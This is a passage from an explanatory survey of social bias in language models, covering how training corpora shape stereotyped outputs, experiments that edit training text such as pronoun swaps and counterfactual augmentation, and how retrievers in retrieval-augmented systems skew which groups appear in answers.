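The articles don't necessarily contain stereotypes. A model trained on accurate histories will write more grimly about a country that has been at war, just as war reporting makes the text near "Arab" in C4 more negative. A distance of zero isn't clearly the right goal either. One method that Huang and colleagues tested makes the model process two versions of a prompt as similarly as possible. They warn that if this is applied too strongly, the word that differs between the prompts starts to lose its effect on the output. If it had no effect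 at all, the model would be perfectly fair by this measure, but its text about bakers would be unrelated to baking.

### Diseases and patients

In medicine, researchers can compare both the corpus and the model's outputs with how common a disease really is in each group. Suppose Black people make up 30% of the people who have some disease, 50% of the patients with it in the training text, and 80% of the patients with it that a model invents. Black patients are then overrepresented in the training text, and even more so in the model's outputs.

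*Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024) measured how strongly particular diseases are associated with race and gender in datasets often used for training, and compared the results with GPT-4's outputs and US disease statistics. OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4's training data, so the datasets are stand-ins, and a match between them and GPT-4's outputs could simply mean that both reflect the same medical literature.

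*Cross-Care* (2024), by Chen and colleagues, also studied associations between diseases and demographic groups in training text. Thaler and colleagues count it among the first studies to link pretraining data directly to a model's bias, but note that it covered a limited corpus. They also say that such work has mainly examined associations inside models, which don't always predict what a model writes.

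*Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) compared models trained on different corpora. Models trained on 89 billion tokens of healthcare text prescribed opioids too readily to patients described as American Indian, Alaska Native, Middle Eastern or North African, and not readily enough to elderly patients. Models trained on the general corpora FineWeb or SlimPajama showed different patterns. This suggests that the choice of corpus affects which groups a model treats differently, and that specialist text isn't automatically safer. But the models also differed in design, and the paper describes the patterns as often unpredictable.

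### When the training text doesn't explain the output

The reversal in OLMo raises the question of where the extra women in its outputs came from. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, looked for an answer in OLMo 3, a newer model from the same developer, the Allen Institute for AI. Its training data and intermediate versions are public, so they could test the 7-billion-parameter base model and the version produced by each of three post-training stages. The first two stages were the same kinds used for OLMo. The third, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), rewards the model for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to math problems.

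Each version wrote stories about workers in 15 occupations, 9,600 stories in all, from prompts that didn't state the worker's gender. Another language model then labeled the worker in each story as a man or a woman. On a separate set of stories whose prompts did state the gender, its labels were right 90.5% of the time.

| Stage | Odds of a woman compared with the base model | 95% confidence interval |
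|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.31 times | 1.72 to 3.11 |
| Preference training | 2.77 times | 1.65 to 4.65 |
| RLVR | 3.14 times | 2.14 to 4.62 |

Odds are the probability of a woman divided by the probability of a man. If the base model portrays half the workers in an occupation as women, the odds are 1, and multiplying them by 3.14 gives 76% women. If it portrays 10% as women, the same multiplication gives 26%. Most of the increase came with the first stage. The later increases are smaller, and the intervals overlap heavily, so the steady rise from stage to stage is less certain than the difference from the base model.

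Occupation still mattered far more than the training stage. The odds of a woman were 8.21 times as high for a secretary as for an artist, and 0.006 times as high for a carpenter. If a model made 80% of its artists women, these ratios would mean that 97% of its secretaries and about 2% of its carpenters were women. As in the older OLMo, post-training increased the share of women almost everywhere but left the stereotypes about particular jobs in place.

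Gadhia and colleagues then searched the 2.1 million examples used for supervised fine-tuning. Female words such as "she" and "mother" were only 7.7% more common than male ones (2,412,130 against 2,239,724), and most of the 15 occupations appeared more often with men. They conclude that neither count explains the shift, and they would clearly be right if a model simply reproduced such counts.

The counts may have missed the relevant part of the data. The classifier labeled occupation mentions in what users had written, but fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to imitate the answers. The word list also left out first names. If the answers contain a few thousand stories whose main characters are named Maria or Sarah, the model could learn to make characters women when the request doesn't specify a gender, even though those stories barely change the overall pronoun count. Gadhia and colleagues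 also didn't examine the data for the two later stages. The best test would be to find the requests that leave a character's gender open and count how often the answers choose each gender.

The base model already wrote about more women than US labor statistics would suggest for nearly all of the 84 occupations the researchers first considered, whereas the base version of the older OLMo wrote about fewer. The two models had different training text, but the prompts also differed greatly. Gadhia and colleagues' prompt introduced a personal narrative with details such as "name, gender, ethnicity" filled in, which probably resembles a different sort of web page from one that begins "The plumber works". A corpus contains many associations between gender and plumbing, in novels, manuals and recruitment brochures. Because the prompt affects which of them the model reproduces, no single count for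 the whole corpus could predict both results.

When the prompt specified gender, post-training also increased the variety of stories about men more than that of stories about women. Stories about men became much more varied in content after every stage. Stories about women became slightly more varied after the first stage, but after the later two they weren't measurably more varied than the base model's. Counting female characters would not reveal this difference, which matters because sameness is a large part of what makes a portrayal stereotyped.

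### What current models have in common

In *StereoTales* (2026), Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues looked at stereotypes in 23 models from 10 providers, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini that were current in early 2026. They had the models write about 650,000 short stories in 10 languages. Each prompt fixed one fact about the main character, such as a religion or an income level, and left the model to invent the rest. Three language models then extracted the character's other traits.

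The researchers recorded an association when a trait was at least twice as common for characters with a given fact as for characters overall and the difference was statistically significant. They found 1,580 associations. A panel of 247 people in the UK rated them, and about 15% counted as harmful, meaning that the median rater agreed that they reinforce a harmful stereotype.

All 23 models produced between 20 and 45 harmful associations. Every model gave non-binary characters jobs in the arts unusually often, and 12 gave Jewish characters jobs in finance unusually often. Some of these models score almost perfectly on older tests, including a version of Claude Opus that scored 99.7% on BBQ. A model can decline to guess when it answers BBQ's ambiguous questions, but it has to invent a person when it writes a story. Because there is nothing wrong with a single Jewish banker character, the bias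 becomes visible only across many stories.

A quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that the models probably inherited these from shared pretraining data and similar post-training methods. They didn't examine any model's training data, so this is a conjecture, but it is reasonable because the stereotype linking Jews with money, for example, is centuries old and any large collection of web text will contain it. But developers also train models on text written by other models, which could spread an association between companies' models without a common corpus. The same three models extracted the traits from every story, so any stereotype they used to fill gaps would appear to be shared by all 23 models. Manual checks in English and French found few invented traits, which makes this less likely in those two languages.

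The differences between languages are harder to explain by a common body of training text. About half of a model's harmful associations appeared in no more than two of the 10 languages. In English, for example, models tended to portray Latin American immigrants as poorly educated. The researchers found no clear relationship between the amount of training text in a language and the number of harmful associations. They think models adopt the stereotypes in each language's training text, which is plausible but also untested. If they are right, an audit of an English corpus such as C4 would be of little use for predicting what a model will write in Hindi.

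## What happens to a model when its training text is edited

An experiment can test whether the text in Dolma influenced OLMo's outputs, which the resemblance between them can't show on its own. Researchers train one copy of a model on the original text and another on an edited version, keep everything else the same, and give both the same test. If the scores differ by more than chance would explain, the edit caused the difference.

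Training a large model twice is expensive, so researchers usually start from a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. From there they train once on the original text and once on the edited text. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) found in *Rewriting History* that repeating the same stretch of training, with the same text in the same order, gave different results each time, which they attribute to how the work is split across processors. A difference between a single pair of runs may therefore be due to chance, and even a reliable difference shows only that the edited text was one cause of the behavior.

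### Turning "he" into "she"

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known experiment of this kind on Pythia, a set of 16 models they trained on the Pile. For models of four sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they repeated the last 7% of training (21 billion tokens) with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also repeated the last 21%. They kept everything else the same, including the order of the text, which can affect a model's biases.

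The models were retested with a modified version of WinoBias. The model reads a sentence about, say, a mover and a librarian, then chooses whether "him" or "her" could replace "the librarian". A score of 1 means the model always picks the stereotypical pronoun, and 0.5 is meant to indicate no bias. The edit lowered the score at every model size, and the largest model went from favoring stereotypes to favoring their reverse. Bias on CrowS-Pairs also fell, most clearly in the larger models, although those scores fluctuated during training. The models were only slightly worse at a general test of predicting text.

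This is strong evidence that pronouns in the training text cause some of the measured bias and that a late edit to the text can change it, but weaker evidence that the models became fairer. The edited text almost never used "he", even for plumbers. If about half the test items concern jobs associated with women, a model that always answers "her" will score about 0.5 and look unbiased. Separate results for each occupation would show whether the models had lost the stereotypes or just acquired a general preference for "her".

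Nadkarni and colleagues made a more targeted edit, using early checkpoints of OLMo 2 with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They picked WinoBias sentence pairs that a checkpoint got right with the stereotypical pronoun and wrong with the other one. They then searched the training text just before that checkpoint for documents that named the professions in those pairs, and reversed the stereotypical pronouns. They ran separate experiments for male-dominated and female-dominated jobs.

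The gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences shrank in all four cases, averaged over three runs each, even though the edits changed only 0.4% to 0.7% of the tokens, in 4.5% to 12.1% of the documents. However, the test sets had only 18 to 91 sentence pairs, and the researchers tested the models immediately after training on the edited text. A full training run would continue through far more unedited text, which could restore the association.

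An experiment in the same paper tested how much co-occurrence contributes to learning facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Replacing recent documents that mentioned both "Paris" and "France" made the model less likely to learn the fact, but accuracy on such facts stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either name stopped the model from learning the fact at all. If models learn group associations in a similar way, the pronouns near a job title only partly explain which gender a model associates with that job.

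### Swapping the words in one sentence

Pythia's edit went in one direction, but counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), the most common editing technique in this research, usually aims for balance by creating copies of sentences with the group changed. For example, from "The nurse took off her coat because she was hot," CDA would create "The nurse took off his coat because he was hot."

1. Make a list of word pairs, such as she/he, woman/man and aunt/uncle.
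2. Find the listed words in the sentence, here "her" and "she".
3. Work out the grammar. "Her" becomes "his" in this sentence, but it would become "him" in "The doctor thanked her." Software that labels parts of speech can usually tell the two apart.
4. Swap the words, which gives "The nurse took off his coat because he was hot."
5. Either keep both sentences or discard the original. *FairLangProc* (2025), which describes a software package for such edits, calls these options two-sided and one-sided CDA.

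Suppose a share $q$ of the nurses in a corpus are "she". Two-sided CDA gives every sentence a partner of the other gender, so the split becomes 50:50 whatever $q$ was. One-sided CDA gives the same average if it swaps each sentence, in either direction, with a probability of one half:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}q + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-q) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

If the edit only swaps male words for female ones, the share of "she" rises from $q$ to $q + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-q)$. For plumbers, a share of 5% rises to 52.5%, which is close to balance. But if 90% of nurses were already "she", the edit raises that to 95% and strengthens the stereotype.

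Swapping also produces a lot of nonsense. "Mary said she was tired" becomes "Mary said he was tired" unless the program also changes names. A sentence about women winning the vote becomes false history, and one about a woman's pregnancy describes a pregnant man, which is rarely what the writer meant. A sentence denying that only women make good nurses becomes one denying that only men do, which hardly anyone claims.

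In many other languages, changing the gender of a sentence takes more than a list of word pairs. In Spanish, "la enfermera está cansada" (the nurse is tired) becomes "el enfermero está cansado", with changes to the article, the noun and the adjective. Editing only English text may not help speakers of other languages. *Bias Beyond English* (2025) cites earlier research in which further training on English data increased a multilingual model's bias in French and German.

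Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, measured how often swaps go wrong in ordinary text. They compared simple CDA with a more careful version that skips sentences about history or politics and uses a language model to choose most replacement words and check the results. One person judged 100 sentences for each method and attribute. Leaving a sentence unchanged counted as correct if a swap would have been wrong.

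| Attribute | Simple CDA: correct decisions | Simple CDA: cut in imbalance | Careful CDA: correct decisions | Careful CDA: cut in imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 40% | 44% | 77% | 63% |
| Age | 23% | 85% | 78% | 6% |
| Religion | 6% | 47% | 46% | 7% |

For age and religion, the careful method barely changed the balance because so few sentences were safe to edit. English marks gender in pronouns even when gender is irrelevant, but writers seldom mention a person's religion unless the sentence depends on it. For example, changing one word can't turn a sentence about a Muslim fasting during Ramadan into one about a Buddhist.

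### Better text, mixed results

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) was the last step of Görge and colleagues' pipeline. The earlier steps built lists of words for each group, measured how unevenly the groups appeared, and deleted sentences that expressed strong stereotypes. To find those sentences, one language model flagged candidates, a second identified features such as how broadly each sentence generalizes, and a formula turned those features into a score. On 134 sentences from real text, the detector matched human judgment 79.9% of the time. It had trouble with negated stereotypes, so it may well delete some sentences that rebut stereotypes.

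The researchers ran the pipeline on a 50-million-token mix of web pages, news and Wikipedia. Male words made up 72% of the gendered words in this mix. The pipeline removed 13,452 sentences as gender stereotypes, and careful counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) reduced the imbalance to the equivalent of a 58:42 split.

Görge and colleagues then fine-tuned three models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on the edited text. They also fine-tuned each model on the unedited text, to separate the effect of the edit from the effect of further training on any text. Many earlier studies couldn't do this because they compared the fine-tuned models only with the original. For another comparison, they fine-tuned each model on a version of the text by other researchers that replaced gendered words with neutral ones such as "they". The table below shows the results for the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B.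 The two columns on jobs give the share of gendered words that referred to women when the model completed sentences such as "The nurse is a".

| Fine-tuning text | CrowS-Pairs (ideal 0.5) | BBQ (ideal 0) | Women's share, "female" jobs | Women's share, "male" jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.641 | 0.112 | 71% | 21% |
| Unedited | 0.603 | 0.016 | 60% | 20% |
| Gender-neutral | 0.641 | 0.155 | 55% | 23% |
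| Simple CDA | 0.631 | 0.056 | 85% | 64% |
| Careful CDA | 0.625 | 0.077 | 74% | 47% |

Both CDA versions scored better than the original model on CrowS-Pairs and BBQ, but training on the unedited text gave even better scores, so the improvement can't be attributed to the edits. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the edited texts gave better results than the unedited text on these two tests, but not on two others. The smallest model scored worse on CrowS-Pairs after training on edited text than on unedited text. The researchers report one result for each combination, so some of these differences may be noise.

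The job completions show a clearer effect. Careful CDA raised women's share in male-dominated jobs from 20% to 47%, close to even, but it also raised their share in female-dominated jobs from 60% to 74%. Görge and colleagues call this overcorrection minimal, which is fair compared with the original model's 71% but not with the 60% after training on unedited text. Some overcorrection is expected because their method only replaced words for men, the more common group. In the two smaller models, women's share in female-dominated jobs reached 87% and 95%.

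Fine-tuning also lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, from 60.0% to between 53.6% and 54.9%. The unedited text caused the largest drop, so the edits don't seem to have reduced the model's ability.

The experiment's main weakness is its scale. The fine-tuning text had 18.7 million tokens, while Llama 3 models trained on roughly 15 trillion, about 800,000 times as many. The mixed results are good evidence against quick fixes like this one, but they provide little evidence about the effect of editing the text before pretraining.

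### Small models trained from scratch

Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, edited a whole pretraining corpus. This was practical because the corpus has only about 100 million words, close to the size of WikiText-103. It contains speech addressed to children, children's books, subtitles and some Wikipedia text. One training run takes about 30 hours of processor time, compared with more than 500 for BERT, a Google model from 2018 that fills in missing words.

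The researchers first checked whether the small model is a reasonable stand-in for BERT. In both models' training corpora, male words outnumber female ones and Christian terms are the most common religious terms. But the small model's corpus has more than three times the share of toxic sentences found in BERT's, and a quarter of the share of Muslim terms. The researchers then applied several debiasing methods to both models after training. The resulting changes in bias and language ability had a correlation of 0.981 between the two models. That figure overstates the similarity, because it is calculated using the weighting of the two measures that gives the highest correlation, and only a handful of methods were tested.

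The bias score was the average of a model's CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet scores. Among 25 existing models, those that were better at language tended to score as more biased, so an edit might lower the bias score just by making a model worse at language. The researchers trained control models to rule this out.

| Edit before pretraining | Effect on bias | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Add gender-swapped copies of sentences (corpus grows by 59%) | clear reduction | duplicating random sentences hurt ability as much but reduced bias only slightly |
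| Delete toxic and hateful sentences | clear reduction | deleting as many harmless sentences hurt ability as much but reduced bias less |
| Have a language model rewrite toxic sentences politely | small reduction | none |
| Have a language model swap gender and race at random | larger reduction than gender swaps | none |

The first two results are the most convincing because of the controls, and the gender-swap result held across four random seeds. The last method also slightly improved the model's language ability. Rewriting toxic sentences worked surprisingly badly. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that the rewriting model added its own biases, but it is also possible that the polite versions kept the stereotypes, since the rewriting model was told to preserve the meaning.

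An average of two general bias tests can't show which associations changed. The model fills in blanks rather than writing stories or answering questions, so the study also can't show whether its portrayals of people would improve. The researchers recommend using small models to find promising edits and testing those on larger ones.

### After post-training

None of these experiments measured whether the effects of editing pretraining text last through post-training. Two other studies offer indirect evidence that makes the case for editing less clear.

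Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo 7B and T5 (which Google pretrained on C4), each on both models' instruction data. They measured 32 cognitive biases, including stereotyping. Models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models with the same instruction data. This suggests that what a model learns from its corpus can last through fine-tuning, so the effects of editing that corpus might last too. But OLMo and T5 also differ in design, and most of the 32 biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number, have nothing to do with social groups. The shift toward women in OLMo's stories after post-training shows that some group associations change a lot.

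Removing toxic text from training data can also make a model harder to correct later. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained 1-billion-parameter models on C4 with added text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. They kept the amount of C4 text constant and raised 4chan's share of the total from 0% to 25%. As the share rose, the base models became more toxic, but they also became better at recognizing toxic statements, and a method that suppresses toxicity during text generation worked better on them. With this method, models trained on a moderate amount of 4chan text were less toxic than the model trained on C4 alone.

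Li and colleagues' explanation is that a model's representation of a rare concept overlaps with those of unrelated concepts, so suppressing it damages other abilities. With more toxic examples, the model represents toxicity more distinctly, so developers can suppress it with less damage. This doesn't contradict Trhlik and colleagues' finding that deleting toxic sentences reduces bias, because they tested a model without later correction. Toxicity also differs from stereotyping, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with polite but stereotyped text.

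### Larger models

The evidence on how model size changes the effect of editing is inconsistent. In Pythia, the effect of swapping pronouns grew with model size. In OLMo 2, it was larger in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the 7-billion-parameter one, but the smaller model started out more biased and trained on edited text for more steps. In Görge and colleagues' experiment, the smaller models overcorrected more. The largest model in any of these editing experiments had 8 billion parameters, so predictions about much larger models are guesses.

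Li and colleagues added text to C4 but did not change how its existing pages describe anyone, and none of these experiments edited WikiText-103. Researchers could test C4 directly by training one model on it and another on C4 plus the pages about gay people that its banned-word list removed, then comparing what the two models write.

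## How a retriever chooses documents about social groups

In a retrieval system, the generator receives only the few passages that the retriever picks, so it can end up with passages only about men even when the corpus has plenty of text about women. Most research on how retrievers choose passages uses Wikipedia, general web text or online comments, so it applies only indirectly to C4 and WikiText-103.

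### From corpus to prompt

Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues, in *ReFaRAG*, describe the standard procedure:

1. Software cuts every document into chunks, for example at paragraph breaks.
2. An embedder turns each chunk into a vector, which is an embedding of a whole passage instead of a single word. Similar chunks get similar vectors.
3. The system stores the vectors in an index that it can search quickly.
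4. When a user asks a question, the same embedder turns the query into a vector.
5. The system ranks the chunks by how close their vectors are to the query's.
6. It adds the top few chunks to the prompt, and the generator writes an answer.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For a query vector $\mathbf{q}$ and a chunk vector $\mathbf{d}$, it is

$$\cos(\mathbf{q}, \mathbf{d}) = \frac{\mathbf{q} \cdot \mathbf{d}}{\lVert \mathbf{q} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{d} \rVert},$$

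which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A chunk that just misses the cutoff has no effect on the answer, so a tiny difference in similarity can matter a lot.

BM25, an older method, matches words instead. It gives a chunk points for each query word it contains, with more points for rare words and a deduction for length. A BM25 search for "nurse" won't find a passage that says only "ward sister", but an embedder probably will, because it has learned that the terms are related. An embedder can learn to relate jobs to genders in the same way.

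### One query, three passages

A dataset for testing search engines includes the query "career opportunities nurse" and three passages that are the same except that they recommend nursing as a career for women, for men or for "you". The vectors below are invented. The first number is how much a text is about nursing careers, and the second is positive for female associations and negative for male ones.

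| Text | Vector | Similarity to the query |
|---|---|---|
| Query | (0.96, 0.28) | |
| Passage for "you" | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.96 |
| Passage for women | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.94 |
| Passage for men | (0.80, −0.60) | 0.60 |

The query names no gender, but this embedder has learned to place "nurse" slightly toward the female side. A system that returns two passages would leave out the passage about men. If the second number in the query's vector were zero, the passages about women and men would tie at 0.80. They also tie under BM25, because the query contains neither "women" nor "men."

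Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models*, tested five small embedders on the full dataset, which has 118 queries that name no gender. Many documents scored about the same in their neutral, male and female versions. Where the scores differed, the neutral version tended to score highest, and the male version tended to score higher than the female one. The researchers don't report how often this would change which documents a system returns.

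Chen and colleagues traced the gender differences in the retriever's scores to the embeddings of gendered words and to a few components late in the network. They could shift scores toward either gender by adjusting these components. But the same components also help match words in the query with words in the document, so suppressing gender there could make the search worse. They left the effect on search quality for later work.

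Newer embedders have similar associations. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compared job postings that stress "communal" traits, such as cooperation and care, with postings that stress traits such as independence. In two current embedders, from the Gemma and Qwen3 families, the communal postings lay closer to female terms, with effect sizes of 1.01 to 1.45. An effect size divides the difference between two groups of texts by the overall spread of their scores, so it can be large even when the distances hardly differ. *Unified Work Embeddings* (2025) likewise found significant gender associations in embedders built for job-related text. These results show the associations exist, but not that a job search would return different postings.

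### Three causes of a skewed selection

A search for "important philosophers" might return four men for several reasons. The corpus may contain few passages about female philosophers. The embedder may place "philosopher" closer to passages about men, so passages about women rank low even when the corpus has plenty of them. Or the user may have put the association into the query, for example by typing "great men of philosophy" instead.

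Each cause can be tested separately. Counting the relevant passages about women shows whether the corpus has enough of them. Swapping the gendered words in a passage, as in the nursing example, isolates the embedder's effect, and rewording only the query isolates the effect of its wording. Few studies separate the causes this clearly.

### Too little to find

In *Generating Full Length Wikipedia Biographies*, Fan and Gardent (2022) studied a shortage of material in the corpus. Given a person's name and occupation, their system searched Common Crawl, the archive behind C4, for up to 20 pages outside Wikipedia. It then wrote each section of the biography from the roughly 40 most relevant sentences in those pages.

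One study compared a general sample of Wikipedia biographies with 1,527 biographies of women that editors had rated Good or Featured. On average, the web pages in the search results contained 39.8% of the words in the general sample's biographies but only 24.9% of the words in the women's biographies. The table shows how closely the generated text matched the real article on ROUGE-L, a score based on shared sequences of words. The simpler system read only about the first 1,000 words of the search results.

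| Biographies | First results only | Most relevant sentences | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| General sample | 19.0 | 21.4 | 2.4 |
| Women | 17.4 | 18.8 | 1.4 |
| Women in science | 18.2 | 19.3 | 1.1 |
| Women in Asia | 16.7 | 17.9 | 1.2 |
| Women in Africa | 16.4 | 17.1 | 0.7 |

Better selection helped least for African women, probably because there was less to select from. The researchers checked 250 sentences from real biographies by hand and found that about half of the information was missing from the web pages altogether. The rest was at least partly there, but the system hadn't picked it out, so adding documents would solve only part of the problem.

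This comparison of women with men is imperfect because the general sample includes women, and the two sets differ in length and probably in occupation. Matching each woman with a similar man, as Field and colleagues did for Wikipedia, would be a better test. But the shortage could be worse for other women, since those with Good or Featured articles are probably better documented than most.

### Adding a demographic word to the query

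Oliveira, Silva and Fontão (2025), in *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, kept the corpus and embedder fixed and changed the query. They took 100 short texts and made 21 versions of each by adding a term for a race, gender, sexual orientation or age. The retriever then found the four closest matches for each version among about 140,000 online comments, some of which people had labeled toxic.

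The researchers counted a violation whenever the number of toxic comments among the four changed, whether it rose or fell. Replacing all four comments didn't count if the number of toxic ones stayed the same. By this standard, the added word caused a violation in 599 of 2,100 cases, or 28.52%.

Race accounted for 47.08% of the violations, sexual orientation for 28.88%, gender for 13.36% and age for 7.85%. Oliveira and colleagues conclude that racial terms are especially disruptive, but these figures are shares of the violations, not violation rates, and they don't report how many of the 21 terms were racial. If 10 were, race would make up 47.6% of the cases and its violation rate would be about average.

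The study also has no control that adds ordinary words to the queries. Adding "tall" or "from Ohio" would change some of the four comments too, and the study doesn't measure how often, so it's hard to say how much of the 28.52% is specific to social groups. Part of the effect may come from the corpus, since comments that mention minorities are more likely to have a toxic label.

Three small language models then classified the sentiment of each text with the retrieved comments in the prompt. Their classifications changed in 18% to 33% of cases, and race again accounted for about half of the changes. The researchers infer that retrieval is the main cause. But if most of the terms were racial, race would account for the largest share of both kinds of failure even if the two were unrelated. Running the same models without retrieval would help show whether retrieval is the main cause.

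### Offsetting one bias with another

Retrieval can also select men for one question and women for the next, depending on how the corpus, embedder and generator combine. *Mitigating Bias in RAG* (Kim, Springer et al., 2025) gives the example of a request for a famous singer. An embedder that favors men might retrieve a document about Michael Jackson, while a corpus with more text about women makes one about Whitney Houston more likely. The generator may also favor one gender.

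To measure these leans, they wrote questions that either a man or a woman could correctly answer, such as which athlete is known for breaking records. They scored each component from −1 (only men) to 1 (only women) and proposed a simple relationship:

$$R_b = s \cdot E_b + L_b + \varepsilon.$$

Here $R_b$ is the score of the whole system's answers, $E_b$ is the score of the top retrieved document, and $L_b$ is the score of the language model without retrieval. The sensitivity $s$ measures how strongly the answers follow the retrieved documents, and $\varepsilon$ covers everything else.

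The original embedder scored −0.25 with documents drawn from Wikipedia, and six language models scored between −0.51 and −0.67 without retrieval. Kim and colleagues then retrained the embedder into 120 versions for gender and political bias and connected 40 of them to the six models. For both kinds of bias, the bias in the models' answers changed roughly linearly with the embedder's score.

The embedder that balanced the answers was not a neutral one. For gender, it scored between 0.32 and 0.38, which would mean that about two-thirds of the retrieved documents concerned women if each concerned one gender. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the system scored −0.62 with the original embedder and about 0 with one that scored 0.38, which implies a sensitivity of

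$$\frac{0 - (-0.62)}{0.38 - (-0.25)} \approx 0.98.$$

Its answers followed the retrieved documents almost one for one. A neutral embedder would still have left the system at roughly −0.37. The adjustment had little effect on search quality. On a standard measure of whether the top result is relevant, the balancing embedders scored 0.519 to 0.528, compared with 0.526 for the original.

The score $E_b$ also reflects the corpus, as the researchers note, so a value of −0.25 doesn't show that the embedder itself favors men. The embedder may just be retrieving what Wikipedia mostly contains. Choosing at random among the top eight documents didn't help, because most of those were also about men. In a small corpus whose gender balance the researchers could vary, the best embedder remained close to the best after a slight shift in that balance.

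The method is hard to use because the right adjustment depends on the generator. If an operator adjusted the embedder to offset one model's lean toward men and then switched to a model without that lean, the system would lean toward women. On political questions, the models followed the documents less closely, and no version of the embedder could balance one Qwen model. The gender test counts only whom the answers name, so a system could pass it and still describe women in stereotyped ways.

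### Which component matters most

In *Does RAG Introduce Unfairness in LLMs?* (2024), Wu, Li and colleagues changed one component of a retrieval system at a time. In their main test, they gave the system a topic and two relevant Wikipedia articles, one about a woman and one about a man, and asked which was relevant. Picking either article or both counted as correct. The fairness score is the share of correct answers that picked only the woman's article minus the share that picked only the man's.

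Basic retrieval barely changed the overall score (−0.015 without it, −0.022 with it), but results differed greatly between retrievers. BM25 leaned toward women, for reasons that are unclear. E5-base, a small embedder, was close to balanced, while the larger E5-large leaned toward men because it ranked the relevant articles about women lower. Components that shorten the retrieved text or decide whether to search made little difference. A larger generator shifted the answers toward men.

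The number and order of documents also affected the results. With one retrieved document, most of the systems leaned toward women, but with five they were nearly balanced. When the researchers supplied the two correct articles, the score was −0.133 with the man's article first and −0.009 with the woman's first.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the retriever has the most influence on fairness, and their results support this for the task they tested. The direction of the effect is much less predictable. When neither article was relevant, retrieval cut accuracy from 52% to 22% and increased the model's lean toward women. In a similar test of location, retrieval made the system more balanced: the model favored non-Europeans by 0.119 without it and Europeans by 0.029 with it. A fairness result for one retriever and one kind of question may therefore not hold for another.

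### Reranking and its cost

A developer can reorder the retrieved documents instead of retraining the embedder. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, using Wikipedia biographies of historical figures. A typical question asked for a philosopher whose work had an impact, with Plato and Susanne Langer as the choices. About a quarter of the biographies were about women (a score of −0.491 on the same scale from −1 to 1), but only a tenth of the top retrieved documents were (−0.8).

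The difference may come from the corpus rather than the embedder. If most of the women in the corpus belong to a few occupations, documents about men will rank first for all the others. Keeping only the top result also excludes documents that score almost as high, just as always choosing the most probable word excludes words that are almost as probable.

The researchers' method, FARO, first measures how strongly a generator's answers depend on the document in each position. It then gives document $i$ in position $p$ an adjusted score:

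$$\text{Rel}_{q,i} - \frac{\mu}{|Q|}\, w_p\, a_i.$$

$\text{Rel}_{q,i}$ is the document's similarity to question $q$, $|Q|$ is the number of questions, $w_p$ is the influence of the position, and $a_i$ is 1 for a woman's biography and −1 for a man's. When $w_p$ is positive, a negative $\mu$ moves women's biographies up the ranking. FARO tries 81 values of $\mu$ and keeps the most relevant selection whose predicted output score is within 0.1 of zero.

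The table shows the results with two and five documents. Relevance is 1 if the system uses the most relevant of 20 candidates and 0 if it uses the least relevant.

| Generator | Documents | Output score before | Output score after | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 2 | −0.80 | 0.02 | 0.89 |
| Llama | 5 | −0.66 | −0.13 | 0.99 |
| Gemma | 2 | −0.49 | −0.09 | 0.84 |
| Gemma | 5 | −0.42 | −0.25 | 0.97 |
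| Mistral | 2 | −0.76 | 0.08 | 0.83 |
| Mistral | 5 | −0.50 | −0.15 | 0.91 |
| Qwen | 2 | −0.76 | −0.02 | 0.83 |
| Qwen | 5 | −0.48 | −0.09 | 0.95 |

Reranking works, though three of the results with five documents missed the target of 0.1. Gemma refused about half the questions before reranking, and because refusals count as zero, it looks more balanced than it is. The trade-off was worse than for political questions in most settings, because the candidates included fewer women and the system had to go further down the list to find them.

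The researchers didn't measure whether the answers got worse, so it's hard to say how a relevance of 0.83 affects users. They also took relevance from the embedder's similarity scores. If the embedder underrates passages about women, some of the apparent loss of relevance comes from correcting that error.

### Is a skewed retriever doing its job?

One view is that a retriever should return what is most common in its corpus. On this view, if three-quarters of the biographies in a collection are about men, a search should mostly return biographies of men, and evening out the results would misrepresent the sources.

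For many queries, a retriever should favor documents about one group. A search for commanders of Union armies in the American Civil War should return documents about men, and Chen and colleagues point out that searches about ovarian cancer should favor documents about women. Zhao and colleagues also say that equal numbers are not a general requirement. They aimed for balance because they designed their questions so that both answers were equally good.

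But in their study, women made up a quarter of the collection and only a tenth of the top results, so the retriever didn't simply reflect the corpus. The objection also doesn't apply to the nursing passages, which differ only in their gendered words, and the corpus gives no reason to rank one above the other. A corpus's proportions also partly reflect who wrote it and what the filters removed, so it isn't obvious that a retriever should match them exactly.

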